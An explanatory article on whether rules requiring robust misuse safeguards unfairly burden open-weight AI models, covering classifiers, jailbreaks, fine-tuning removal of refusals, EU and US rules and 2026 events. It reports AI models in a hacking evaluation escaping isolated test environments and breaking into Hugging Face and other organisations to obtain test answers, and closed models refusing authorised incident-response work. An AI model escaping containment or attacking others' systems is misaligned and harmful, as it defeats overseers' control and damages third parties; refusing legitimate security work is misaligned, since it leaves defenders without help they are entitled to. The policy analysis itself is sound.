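# The double-standard objection to safeguard robustness requirements for open-weight AI models

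## How open and closed models are protected, and what the rules ask

Some rules and proposals call for AI developers to show that a model's protections against misuse withstand deliberate attempts to defeat them. This is very hard for developers who publish their model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how it behaves, for anyone to download, because whoever has the weights can change them. Defenders of open release object that this is a double standard, since attackers also get past the protections on company-run models. In their view, such rules penalise open release for lacking robust protections that access through a company's service doesn't reliably provide either.

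An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and modify. Such models are cheaper and more flexible for users but harder to control after release, as Axios noted in *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). Chinese companies dominate the field, and the best-known examples are Moonshot AI's Kimi and Alibaba's Qwen. Users can reach a closed model only through an app or API run by the developer or a licensed host. An API is a connection over which one program sends requests to another. Anthropic's Claude and the main models of OpenAI and Google are closed, although OpenAI has also published an open-weight model. A safeguard is any measure, inside the model or around it, meant to stop the model from helping with serious harm.

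### The path of a request through a closed service

Suppose someone asks a chatbot for help making a dangerous virus spread more easily. In a closed service, the request goes to the company's servers, linked to an account. A well-protected service first runs the request through an input classifier, a separate and usually smaller AI system that blocks requests it classifies as harmful.

If the request gets through, the model begins to answer, and its refusal training may lead it to decline. During that training, the developer gave the model many examples of harmful requests and rewarded it for declining them, so the tendency to refuse is part of the weights. An output classifier screens the answer, often while the model is still producing it, and can cut it off partway.

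Account-level monitoring is slower and looks at users rather than single messages. The company records what each account asks, and its software and staff search those records for patterns, since a person can break up a harmful project into questions that look innocent one at a time. The company can then limit how much the account may ask, or ban its owner. It can also retrain a classifier when it learns of a new way to evade it, and every user gets the repaired version at once. These powers make up retained control, which is what a developer can still do after release because it runs the model, including withdrawing it.

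Services differ in how many of these layers they run, and some companies keep their strictest classifiers for a few subjects such as biological weapons. How much protection the layers give together depends on whether they fail on the same requests. Suppose the input classifier, the refusal training and the output classifier each let through one harmful request in ten. If they fail independently, one request in a thousand gets past all three, but if the same disguise fools every layer, one in ten still does. Only testing can show where real services fall between those two figures.

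### What remains after a download

A person who downloads an open-weight model receives a large file of numbers, called weights. Refusal training comes with the download because it is part of those numbers. So do any gaps in the model's knowledge that the developer created by removing dangerous material from the training data. Classifiers are separate programs. The developer can publish one with the weights, and a careful business may well run it, but users can choose not to. The developer cannot monitor accounts, because users have no account with it and it receives no record of use. It can publish a better-protected version later, but the old copies will still work. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has made the loss of these controls central to the case against treating open and closed releases alike, as Axios reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*.

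The two arrangements overlap somewhat. Many people use open-weight models through a hosting company, which can screen requests and ban customers much as a closed developer does. But someone intent on misuse can use a less careful host, or rent or buy the hardware to run the model themselves. The largest models need more hardware than an ordinary home computer has. Some companies also let customers fine-tune a closed model, meaning train it further on their own examples. This can weaken a closed model's refusals too, but it happens on the company's servers, where the company can inspect the examples and refuse the job.

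### Jailbreaks and safeguard removal

Attackers defeat safeguards in two quite different ways. As a harmless example, suppose a publisher trains a chatbot to discuss its detective novels without revealing the culprit.

A jailbreak is a way of prompting that gets a model to give help its safeguards should have blocked. For example, a reader might find wording that makes the publisher's chatbot name the murderer in a novel. A universal jailbreak is reusable and works on most harmful requests in a whole domain, such as biology or hacking. For the publisher, it would be a single piece of text that a reader could paste in front of a question about nearly any book in the catalogue to get the ending. Universal jailbreaks matter more than single ones because a serious misuser has many questions, and because one person can find the wording and share it with people who have no skill.

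Safeguard removal means changing a model's weights, or switching off its filters, so that it no longer refuses. If the publisher released the chatbot's weights, a reader could train the model a little further until it discussed endings as freely as anything else. The reader would then no longer need clever wording and could share the altered copy. Tamper resistance is how much effort it takes to undo a model's built-in safeguards by modifying its weights. The chatbot has almost none if the retraining takes an afternoon on one rented machine, and a lot if it takes a skilled team several months or ruins the model's knowledge of the novels.

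Marginal risk is the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do with other available tools. In the publisher example, it is small if every ending is already in an online encyclopedia. Residual risk is the harm still expected after accounting for all safeguards. A model with poor safeguards can have high residual risk but low marginal risk if equally capable models without safeguards are already in circulation. Much of the disagreement about open weights is over whether rules should measure marginal or residual risk.

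### The European Code of Practice

A robustness requirement is a rule, standard or commitment that safeguards must withstand deliberate attempts to defeat them. Some are private proposals, such as the Minimal Standard of the research group FAR.AI. The most important one with official backing is in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), whose safety and security chapter gives companies a way to comply with the European Union's AI Act. In Measure 5.1 of that chapter, signatories promise appropriate safeguards, which includes making them "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure (e.g. fine-tuning attacks or jailbreaking)". Signatories are to take into account "the model's release and distribution strategy" when choosing these safeguards.

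The Code gives no figure for how much protection is sufficient. Its glossary defines "appropriate" by reference to the purpose of assessing and reducing systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale harm from the most capable models. The protection required therefore depends on how dangerous the model would be without it, and a model with little ability in biology or hacking needs little. The Code is much more exact about the theft of unreleased weights, describing a non-state attacker as equivalent to about ten experienced professionals working for several months with up to a million euros. It does not describe the person who jailbreaks a model or removes its refusals in the same way, but it does require a company's testers to be at least as good at drawing out a model's abilities as the likely misusers.

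The reference to release strategy could mean that an open-weight developer must build stronger safeguards into the weights, because no outer layers will back them up, or that regulators should ask only for what is feasible for each kind of release. The rest of the chapter favours the first, stricter reading. Samwald and colleagues list "vulnerability to adversarial removal of guardrails" among the sources of systemic risk, alongside release strategy itself. Their examples of safeguards include screening a model's inputs and outputs, vetting users and initially withholding the weights from download. A developer that publishes its weights can still filter training data and train the model to refuse, but it cannot enforce screening or vetting on other people's machines.

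The Code separates three duties that get treated as one in the debate, and the objection does not apply equally to all three. The first is to test safeguards, which means signatories must evaluate whether they work as planned and whether people have circumvented them, including under fine-tuning attacks. The second is to disclose the results in a report to the EU's AI Office, which must describe all the company's safeguards and their limitations, and compare the model's risks with and without them. An open-weight developer can fully meet these two duties even if its results are terrible. It could report, for example, that its own staff removed the model's refusals in a day.

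If the rule treats open developers unfairly, it does so by requiring them to reach a given level of protection. Signatories may go ahead with a model only if they judge its remaining risks acceptable, with a safety margin that allows for attackers defeating the safeguards. Otherwise they must add protection, restrict the release, or withhold, withdraw or recall the model. A terrible result on safeguard robustness can therefore stop a release. Recall works for a closed model but not for one that thousands of people have already copied.

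One provision elsewhere in the chapter accounts for marginal risk by exempting a model from the commitments on protecting weights against theft if its capabilities are inferior to those of a model that anyone can already download. The commitment on safeguards has no such exemption. A company can still consider other available models in its risk analysis, since the drafters list market analyses of rival models' capabilities among the information it may gather.

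The chapter applies to few companies. The AI Act presumes systemic risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (arithmetic steps). In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the drafting chairs said they had assumed that only 5 to 15 providers would have these duties, and warned that the threshold might soon cover hundreds of models. The Act exempts open-source models from some of its paperwork unless they carry systemic risk.

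The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, as it stood in September 2026, lists 21 signatories to the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French company Mistral AI, which publishes the weights of many of its models. xAI signed only the safety chapter. The list includes no Chinese laboratories, and Meta is not on it either. Meta had announced before the first signatures that it would not join, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025).

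Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must still comply with the Act and, as the Commission's *General FAQ* explains, show compliance by other means. The Act itself requires adversarial testing and the mitigation of systemic risk in more general terms than Measure 5.1, whose robustness wording offers a voluntary way to meet those requirements. The Act's enforcement provisions for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026, as the training firm Enterprise DNA reported.

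### What American law requires

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care to prevent mass-casualty and similarly grave harms, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The bill would also have required yearly outside audits and incident reports within 72 hours, with penalties of up to 30 per cent of a model's computing cost for repeat violations. In *California's SB 53*, the Future of Privacy Forum compares these terms with those of the later law.

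That later law, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026 and mainly requires disclosure. Large developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, issue a transparency report with each new model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, closely follows California's law, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53*. Illinois enacted its own law in July 2026. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* reports that the law puts most of its obligations on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and that it takes effect on 1 January 2027, though many duties start in 2028.

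Illinois is the first state to require outside audits, but its law does not set how much attack a safeguard must withstand. The consultancy KPMG describes them as compliance audits, so an auditor checks whether the company has met its obligations under the law. California's statute similarly requires a large developer to follow the framework it publishes, including any promise of robust safeguards, but the developer writes that framework itself. An open-weight developer that candidly described weak tamper resistance could comply with both laws. CSIS, in *Toward a Federal Framework*, sees an emerging consensus across state bills on this model of adopting and publishing safety frameworks.

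Future rules may require testing. Axios reported that Anthropic had endorsed a Massachusetts bill that would require independent testing for catastrophic risks every six months, with public reports on the findings, while OpenAI backed a version without that requirement.

Federal law imposes no general duty on developers to protect their models against misuse. In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order inviting companies to give the government up to 30 days with a powerful new model before sharing it with trusted partners. Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework for AI Oversight and Cybersecurity* explains that the order expressly rules out any reading that would create a mandatory licence or permit, but warns that declining to take part may hurt companies.

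Axios reported in *Scoop* (2026) that the framework officials drew up under the order defines a covered model as closed-source and expressly disclaims any restriction on open models after their release. So the only federal scheme for examining frontier models currently places fewer requirements on open developers than on closed ones, the reverse of the alleged double standard. However, officials told companies in August that they were considering extending the framework to open-weight models, according to Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*.

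Congress could go further. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators were working in September on a draft that would place a duty of care on AI companies, override state AI laws and let the government block unsafe models. Regulators or courts would have to decide what that duty, which is not itself a robustness standard, requires of a developer whose safeguards others can remove. For now, the EU Code is the main official text the objection can be directed at, and the US dispute is largely about what future rules should contain.

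### Why the dispute sharpened in July 2026

Moonshot AI unveiled Kimi K3 on 17 July 2026 and promised to publish its full weights within ten days, as Krywko (2026) reported in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. The model matched the best American systems in several areas, according to The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*. Rules on open weights would now affect models near the front of the field, which American businesses were eager to use because they cost less.

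Hacking is one of the domains that most worry regulators. British and American government institutes tested the model's hacking abilities and found them significantly below those of other frontier models, Axios reported in *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026).

Within days officials in Washington were again discussing limits on Chinese models. According to Axios, in *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026), parts of the administration had considered putting Chinese laboratories on the Commerce Department's Entity List the year before, which would in effect have cut off American access without a licence. They had also considered letting American companies host Chinese models only if the companies guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. Opponents of regulation inside the government had blocked these plans, but some of them had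 since left. David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, accused the leading closed laboratories of wanting the government to eliminate their open-source competition.

These plans concerned where a model came from, whether it might contain hidden weaknesses, and whether its makers had trained it on the outputs of American models. They had little to do with whether safeguards withstand attack. But a strict robustness rule could remove many of the same products from the market as a ban on Chinese models, so people who feared a ban had reason to distrust the rule.

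On 24 July, 77 organisations signed a letter defending open-weight models, according to PPC Land's *Anthropic faces open weights ban accusations as 77 firms sign letter*. Google and OpenAI signed over the following weekend, but Anthropic did not. Amodei replied on 27 July that the company had never advocated a ban, and he called for mandatory safety testing of sufficiently capable models, open or closed, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. The Decoder reported that the administration changed course after the outcry from Silicon Valley and turned to making American models more competitive.

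## The case that the rules apply a double standard

The companies that rallied behind open weights in July 2026 were mostly worried about a ban. Many defenders of open release also have a complaint about fairness, which applies to milder rules too, including the robustness wording in the EU's Code of Practice. In steps, it goes like this:

1. Attackers regularly defeat the safeguards on closed models.
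2. Robustness requirements demand safeguards that withstand attack.
3. In practice, that demand stops only open releases. Closed models stay on sale even after people have broken their safeguards.
4. So the requirements burden openness, not risk.

Good evidence supports the first premise, at least for some companies. FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two closed models, xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

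The second premise is only loosely true. The EU Code's standard is "sufficiently robust" safeguards, and a closed model with a few known jailbreaks could meet it if its other safeguards catch most misuse. The objection is stronger against a regulator who assumes those other safeguards are sufficient and never tests them.

Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion follows only if a closed model with a known jailbreak is about as dangerous as an open model without its refusals. People who make the objection rarely state this fourth premise. Suppose a hundred people want a model's help with an attack. If the closed service still stops ninety of them and the downloaded model stops none, a rule that holds back only the downloaded model matches the difference in risk quite well, even though attackers have defeated the safeguards on both. If the closed service stops only five, the rule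 is hard to defend. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* rejects the fourth premise. It finds that both kinds of model can have safeguards that refuse harmful requests, but that those on open-weight models are much easier to remove.

### Whether the rules stop only open releases

The third premise is the weakest factually, because officials have withheld a closed model whose safeguards weren't robust. In June 2026 the Trump administration used export controls to block distribution of two closed models, Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after hearing of a jailbreak in Fable's safeguards against hacking, according to *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026). The administration also asked OpenAI to restrict the release of GPT-5.6 Sol until it could give assurances about the model's safeguards. The block was temporary, however, and a closed developer in that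 position can repair its safeguards and return to the market.

Some rules even favour open developers. In *AI #179 Part 2*, Zvi Mowshowitz discusses a proposal to require developers to be able to shut their models down, with fines of up to about $20 million a day. It exempts open-weight models because nobody can build a kill switch into a file that strangers have copied. Mowshowitz calls this "special treatment", which open models get precisely because they are unsafe in this way. In August 2026, Tech Policy Press published a similar complaint, arguing that the US government's risk reviews should cover open-weight models as well as closed ones. One of its examples was Kimi K3, which had also escaped from a test environment, though without breaking into anyone else's systems.

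AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) presents the fullest version of the objection. It argues that uncertain legal standards put open developers at a disadvantage, without claiming that rules stop only open releases. Legislators, agencies and courts disagree about what counts as reasonable care, and the customs they can look to come mainly from closed companies. When a licensing authority or a court asks what precautions a closed developer took, the developer can point to its control over who uses its model. An open developer has no such control, so it faces liability with no clear way to comply. On this account, a neutrally worded law can still favour closed release because closed companies' habits define reasonable care.

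AI Frontiers concedes that access restrictions and filters at OpenAI and Anthropic "measurably lower risk across several categories", and that an open model is easier to misuse than an otherwise identical closed one. Its case depends on the extra risk being small. It judged that the best models of August 2025 gave bad actors only negligible advantages, but that judgement is more than a year old, and models have since become far better at hacking.

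The essay also accepts more regulation than its title suggests. It says governments could, if necessary, require developers to get outside evaluations before release, share the findings with public institutes, and document why they decided to release. These requirements resemble the EU Code's duties to test and disclose, which an open developer can meet. The remaining objection is to a required level of protection.

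Most other defenders of open weights make only part of the argument. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) concludes that rules penalising open-weight systems would privilege closed ones, but gives no evidence that attackers defeat closed safeguards. In *The Paramount Importance of Open Models for American AI*, published by the Wilson Center, Michael Frank offers a version of the first premise specific to weapons. He argues that closed models can give much of the same written help as open ones through their APIs, and that the real obstacles for a would-be attacker are hands-on expertise, laboratories, materials and the screening of orders for synthetic DNA. Closed models' ability to give this help is not in dispute, but whether they give it to people with bad intentions depends on how well their safeguards work, which Frank doesn't examine.

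### Whether safety belongs to the model at all

In 2024 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor had already raised a more basic problem than safeguards breaking. They argued, in AI as Normal Technology's *AI safety is not a model property*, that a model usually lacks the information to tell misuse from ordinary use. Their main example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that lures someone to a harmful website. The email itself may be an ordinary request to click a link and finish some task, while the harm is in the website, which the model never sees. A model could reliably refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails, which would make it useless for marketing and much else.

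They say the same of biological weapons, since most questions a weapon-maker would ask are about biology in general. They conclude that safeguards inside the model will miss a lot of misuse and block a lot of innocent work, so the main defences should be where attackers use a model's output. Against phishing, that means email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses, which work whether a person or a model wrote the message.

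Narayanan and Kapoor reasoned that if most of the protection is outside the model, there "might not be a big difference" in safety between open and closed release. But they also described monitoring as a notable potential advantage of closed models, and as a far easier technical problem than building safety into the model itself. The prospect of suspension or prosecution may also deter some people. Narayanan and Kapoor wanted open and closed release compared separately for each kind of misuse, and they complained that developers had published too little for anyone to judge how well monitoring worked.

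Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replied that the right place to intervene is sometimes the model, sometimes the system around it, and sometimes the setting where people use it. Cullen argued that choosing among these takes care, and that blanket statements ruling any of them out are unhelpful. Narayanan and Kapoor allow for this in their essay. They treat sexual abuse material involving children as something a model should refuse to produce whatever the context, and say explicitly that training models to refuse isn't useless. Robustness requirements also apply mainly to a few severe dangers, where some requests, such as one for detailed instructions for making a pathogen more contagious, are alarming even without context.

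The essay therefore supports the double-standard objection less than its title suggests. It describes jailbreaks as "potentially fixable" and says that its real subject is misuse that needs no jailbreak. If this is right, a robustness requirement improves the safety of both open and closed models less than its supporters expect, while placing a greater burden on open developers. That is a reason to ask whether the requirement is worth having, but it doesn't show that closed and open models are equally easy to misuse.

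### Fine-tuning as a shared weakness

The usual argument for restricting open weights is that people can fine-tune away a model's refusals. Gomes (2026), an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, points out in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that this weakness "is not exclusive to open-weight models", since researchers had removed the refusals of both an open model and a closed one, the latter through OpenAI's own fine-tuning service. A policy that restricts only the distribution of weights therefore addresses only part of the problem.

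The experiment shows that closed models are not immune, but it supports only the first premise, and only for closed models whose developers sell fine-tuning. Those developers can restrict the service or stop offering it. The models in the experiment, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2, are also several generations old.

Gomes also worries about what happens when governments restrict access. Few countries have the hardware to train or run advanced models. According to research that Gomes cites, only 39 host public cloud regions, and 30 of those offer the specialised chips that AI needs. If the other countries can't download a model, they must send their data to foreign companies or use whatever they can get through unmonitored, unofficial channels. Restriction could then hide misuse without reducing it. This argument concerns the effects of restricting open release, so it would still apply if closed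 models' safeguards were perfect.

Gomes still wants safeguards. Gomes accepts that the benefits and dangers of open weights are inseparable, and proposes building controls into the chips that run AI. New chips would keep signed records of large training runs and check in periodically with an oversight authority. The most capable models would run only as approved copies on verified hardware, which would prevent unauthorised replication. Gomes has identified a shared weakness, but this last rule is hard to reconcile with open release as most people understand it, and it would apply to the models that worry regulators most.

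### Inspection by outsiders

In the letter of 24 July, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), the signatories argue that relying only on closed models isn't inherently safe, because such models can be "breached, misused, or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect". By contrast, they say, researchers can examine an open-weight model directly, find its flaws and develop remedies. They also warn that depending on a few closed models creates single points of failure.

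An outside researcher can test a downloaded model for as long as needed without the developer's permission, and others can repeat the test on the same weights. With a closed model, the developer may change its classifiers between tests or ban the tester's account. A closed developer's assurances are therefore harder for a regulator to verify, so there is a case for requiring more independent testing of closed models.

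However, inspection also helps attackers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that they may be able to use open-weight models to find weaknesses in similar closed ones. The signatories compare open weights with open-source software, which public scrutiny has helped make more secure. But people who run open-source software usually want security fixes, while someone who wants a model's help with an attack does not and can keep using the old copy.

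The letter's signatories, more than 270 organisations by 3 August, acknowledge that open weights carry "real and distinct risks". They write that a developer no longer controls the weights once it has released them, and that modified versions are difficult to trace or reverse. By calling the risks "distinct", they concede that open release carries risks that closed release doesn't. They never say that the two are equally risky, and they don't mention robustness requirements. They oppose prohibition and what they call "premature restrictions". They ask for rigorous evaluation, attempts by testers to break models, and protections tied to demonstrated harms, so a company could sign the letter and still support mandatory testing.

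### The Hugging Face intrusion

Another version of the objection is that safeguards on closed models are too strict for people doing legitimate work. Its main example is a break-in at Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) reports that an autonomous AI agent entered part of the company's systems and spread through them over a weekend. The agent accessed a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but the company found no sign that the agent had altered the public models on the site.

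The investigators wanted AI to analyse a log of more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions. They first submitted large amounts of real attack material to leading models through commercial APIs. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because, Hugging Face wrote, they "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". The investigators then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on Hugging Face's own computers. They finished in hours work that would usually take days, and the sensitive records never left the company. According to Brookings, Hugging Face later named the closed models that had refused much of the work as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable.

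On 21 July OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its own models had caused the intrusion. It had been measuring the hacking abilities of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable internal prototype in an environment meant to be isolated. The models found a way onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face to get the answers to the test. To see the most the models could do, OpenAI had reduced their tendency to refuse and left off the classifiers that normally protect its public service.

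In *When Guardrails Go Wrong* (2026), the AI researcher and entrepreneur Andrew Ng argued that the episode contradicted the closed companies' story. A closed model had launched the attack, he wrote, other closed models had failed to help the defence because of their safeguards, and an open one had helped instead. Ng accepts that models should refuse some requests, such as those for clearly criminal acts, but would put more emphasis on responsible use than on making the tool itself safe. Brookings similarly calls the lack of closed-model safeguards in open-weight models a "fair critique", but responds with a "mirroring critique" that closed safeguards can stop people from finding and repairing security holes.

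The intrusion shows that a closed developer can fail to contain its own model, which no rule about open weights would address. *Open Models, Closed Minds* (Stout, 2026) concludes that laboratories should prove they can keep their own agents inside their test environments before asking governments to restrict everyone else's models. The intrusion doesn't show that attackers can defeat closed safeguards, since OpenAI had deliberately weakened its own safeguards.

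The investigation is better evidence, but of a different problem, which is that safeguards can be both too weak and too strict. A determined attacker will spend days looking for a way around them, while a company dealing with a break-in has no time to. The law firm Mishcon de Reya reports that commercial providers regularly refuse authorised security work, including analysis of live attackers' tools, even when the client has given written permission. Stricter robustness requirements could make this worse. *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (Axios, 2026) reports that, after the government's action against Fable, security experts warned that laboratories might remove abilities that defenders already rely on. One of them, Katie Moussouris, said that no fix for the jailbreak would leave the model as useful to defenders.

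All this is evidence against badly designed safeguards on any model, but it is little evidence of whether a rule treats open developers unfairly. Hugging Face advised other companies to have a capable model ready to run on their own machines before an incident, but said that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

### Vetted access for defenders

Closed developers can reply that they can verify customers' identities and relax the safeguards for those who do security work. OpenAI describes its programme of this kind as a way to reduce friction for defenders while still preventing data theft and the creation of malware. It added Hugging Face to the programme after the intrusion.

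The rules of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, as updated in October 2026, show how far this reply is right. The lowest of its three tiers covers incident response and malware analysis, which is roughly what Hugging Face was trying to do. Both individuals and organisations can apply. Applicants must verify their identity, describe their work and accept the programme's terms, and organisations must also confirm that they have certain security controls. Anthropic aims to decide within two days.

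Two days is a long time during a break-in, so the programme mostly helps defenders who enrol beforehand. Anthropic acknowledges that even they may have some requests refused. Most participants must also let Anthropic retain their data so that it can watch for misuse, although some organisations are exempt. Data retention is awkward for a victim whose logs contain stolen passwords. Vetted access also requires permission, whereas Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told Forlini that open models let the company work "without asking anyone's permission".

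Vetting therefore solves much of the problem of refusals for defenders who plan ahead, but does less for those who need to keep their data to themselves and so need a model they can run on their own computers. A developer could in principle supply one under contract to vetted organisations without publishing the weights, but small companies and volunteers who maintain software might well miss out. Open weights have an advantage for them, and a regulator should count the loss of that advantage against any rule that keeps such models off the market.

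### What the objection would change

People who make the objection want different things. One could conclude that governments should drop robustness requirements and put their effort elsewhere. Frank comes close to this in arguing that Congress should strengthen biosecurity controls directly. But if attackers also defeat closed safeguards, that could equally be a reason to make closed developers do better. Anyone who wants to drop the requirements would have to show that safeguards prevent too little harm to justify the burden they impose, or that controls elsewhere would prevent the same harm. Frank's point about laboratories and materials is relevant to biological weapons but much less so to hacking, where an attacker needs little beyond a computer.

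A second conclusion is that governments should keep the requirement and apply it equally. This would answer the charge of hypocrisy, but open developers might not like the result. Several current closed models may fail if they must really withstand attack, but their makers can add another safeguard and try again. Open developers would have fewer ways to meet the same demand. *Responsibility follows control* (2026) proposes a different kind of equality, in which each rule targets whoever controls the decision in question. Governments would block a release, open or closed, only when safeguards in products and rules on their use couldn't prevent a serious danger in time. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly suggest that anyone who hosts a model, open or closed, should have to meet standards for monitoring and reporting misuse. This would cover companies that run open-weight models for customers, but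 not people who run them privately.

The remaining option is to judge each release by its marginal risk. Narayanan and Kapoor favour this, and the July letter's request for protections tied to demonstrated harms suggests a similar approach. R Street Institute's *Model Panic*, which accepts that open and closed models both carry risks, asks whether restricting one provider controls a capability or only determines who can get it easily. The marginal-risk approach has the advantage that it doesn't depend on closed and open safeguards being equally weak, but it could also excuse an open model whose safeguards fail.

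It wouldn't always favour open release, though. The first open-weight model with a dangerous new ability could add a lot of risk. Narayanan and Kapoor reported in 2024 that open models added little risk in the automated discovery of software flaws but substantial risk in creating sexual images of people without their consent. The finding on software flaws needs revisiting now that models can find and exploit unknown flaws without human help.

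### The charge of self-interest

Many of the same writers suspect that closed companies support strict rules because they would profit from them. The companies have this incentive because a customer who can't download a free model may have to pay for a closed one. Ng claims that a meaningful share of AI safety work now aims to stoke fear and win favourable regulation, and that closed developers are lobbying to hamstring open competitors that have almost caught up. Stout describes a ban on open-weight models as a legally protected moat for a few American firms, which would also have less reason to fix their own security. AI Frontiers notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have both lobbied for developer licensing and for export controls on the most capable models.

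The closed companies don't act as a bloc, however. OpenAI and Google signed the July letter, but Anthropic did not. Supporters of open models also have financial interests. NVIDIA's early copy of the letter lists 25 signatories, including Meta, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, and NVIDIA itself, which sells chips to people who run models. Delangue's company depends on people sharing open models. The letter also defends distillation, the practice of training one model on another's outputs. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, thought this was the letter's one surprising feature. Developers who want to catch up cheaply with the leading closed models have an obvious interest in keeping distillation legal.

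A company's motives affect how far to trust its word, but they aren't evidence of how easily someone can remove a model's refusals. Anthropic would gain from a rule against weak safeguards whether or not weak safeguards were dangerous, and NVIDIA would gain from more open models whether or not they were safe. Independent researchers can attack both open and closed models and publish what they find, so regulators don't have to take either side's word on this. Regulators have more reason for suspicion when a company makes claims that outsiders can't check, such as how many would-be attackers its monitoring has caught, or when a proposed standard requires exactly the kind of filter that the company backing it already runs.

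## The case that the two kinds of release differ in kind

Many people who want stricter rules for open weights readily admit that attackers get past closed models' safeguards. *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks*, a blog post from February 2026, quotes Amodei himself as writing that "all models can be jailbroken". Their reply to the double-standard objection is about what happens next. It makes four claims:

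1. Breaking a safeguard costs an attacker time, money or skill, even when the attack succeeds.
2. A developer that runs the model can see misuse and cut it off.
3. It can repair the fault for all users at once.
4. It can withdraw the model, while nobody can recall a download.

Each claim answers a different step of the objection.

### The price of breaking a safeguard

The objection starts from the premise that attackers regularly defeat closed models' safeguards, but this premise doesn't distinguish a safeguard that fails after ten minutes of idle typing from one that fails after three months of skilled work. Security engineers have long judged a protection by comparing the effort needed to get around it with the resources of the likely attacker. A four-letter password has 456,976 possible values, which is enough to stop someone typing guesses by hand, but a computer that tries a million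 a second can test them all in under half a second.

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, apply this idea to an imaginary company's AI assistant. The company first pays testers to get a set of harmful requests past its safeguards, and records how many requests each tester gets answered in a given time. It then estimates how likely would-be attackers with little expertise and less than $30,000 are to succeed after a given amount of work, and how long they would keep trying. Safeguards add to the work, so some people give up. The risk the assistant adds is the harm the rest would do, minus the harm people would do without the assistant.

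Suppose a harmful project takes a novice 50 weeks alone, or 20 weeks with a model that answers everything. If getting past the safeguards takes two weeks, the model still saves the novice 28 weeks and the safeguards achieve little. If it takes 40 weeks, the novice would finish sooner without the model. If it takes 15 weeks, the project takes 35 weeks in total, and the value of the safeguards depends on how many people would spend 20 weeks on it but not 35. So a safeguard that everybody knows how to break in principle may prevent most misuse or almost none, depending on how long breaking it takes.

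This claim doesn't by itself separate open from closed models. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, grant that both kinds can be vulnerable to jailbreaks, and they judge tamper resistance by the same standard, how hard it is to defeat. They write that people can undo any model's safeguards with enough fine-tuning, so developers can only hope to make this "sufficiently onerous". An open model with strong tamper resistance could in theory be harder to misuse than a closed model with a weak filter.

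The two kinds of release differ more in who has to do the work of defeating the safeguards. Once one skilled person has removed an open model's refusals and shared the altered copy, everyone else can simply download it. Casper and colleagues report that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable safeguards. But people can also share a universal jailbreak, so a closed model stays hard to misuse only if its developer notices the jailbreak and fixes the fault. The claim about effort therefore relies heavily on the claims about monitoring and repair.

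### Seeing misuse

The objection's second premise is that, to meet robustness requirements, safeguards must withstand attack. The reply is that a closed service has to meet this standard as a whole, and someone who fools its model and classifiers may still lose their account before finishing a long project.

The developer of an open-weight model has no user accounts to close. The February blog post points out that bad actors have access to an open model by default, since they can download it anonymously.

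Licences and laws do little to fill the gap. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that people used Meta's open-weight models for Chinese military purposes although the licence forbade it. Under the European Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model takes on a provider's duties only if the change is significant. Gomes points out that removing refusals takes too little computing power to count as significant.

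But a company that can see misuse may still fail to notice it. The Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face were loose on the internet for several days before the company realised. Anthropic then checked its own records and found that Claude models had broken into three organisations from supposedly sealed test environments, in one case as early as April. Both companies were running internal tests, which may be monitored differently from customers' accounts. Still, the episodes are a reason not to assume that a company knows everything its models are doing.

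### Repairing the fault

The objection's third premise is that robustness rules stop only open releases, because closed models stay on sale after people have broken their safeguards. The reply is that the model still on sale may no longer have the same weakness. In the scheme Clymer and colleagues describe, the company pays people who report jailbreaks, and every 24 hours it retrains the model and its classifiers on the attacks it has found. If the company sees risk rising towards its limit faster than it can repair the faults, it restricts access.

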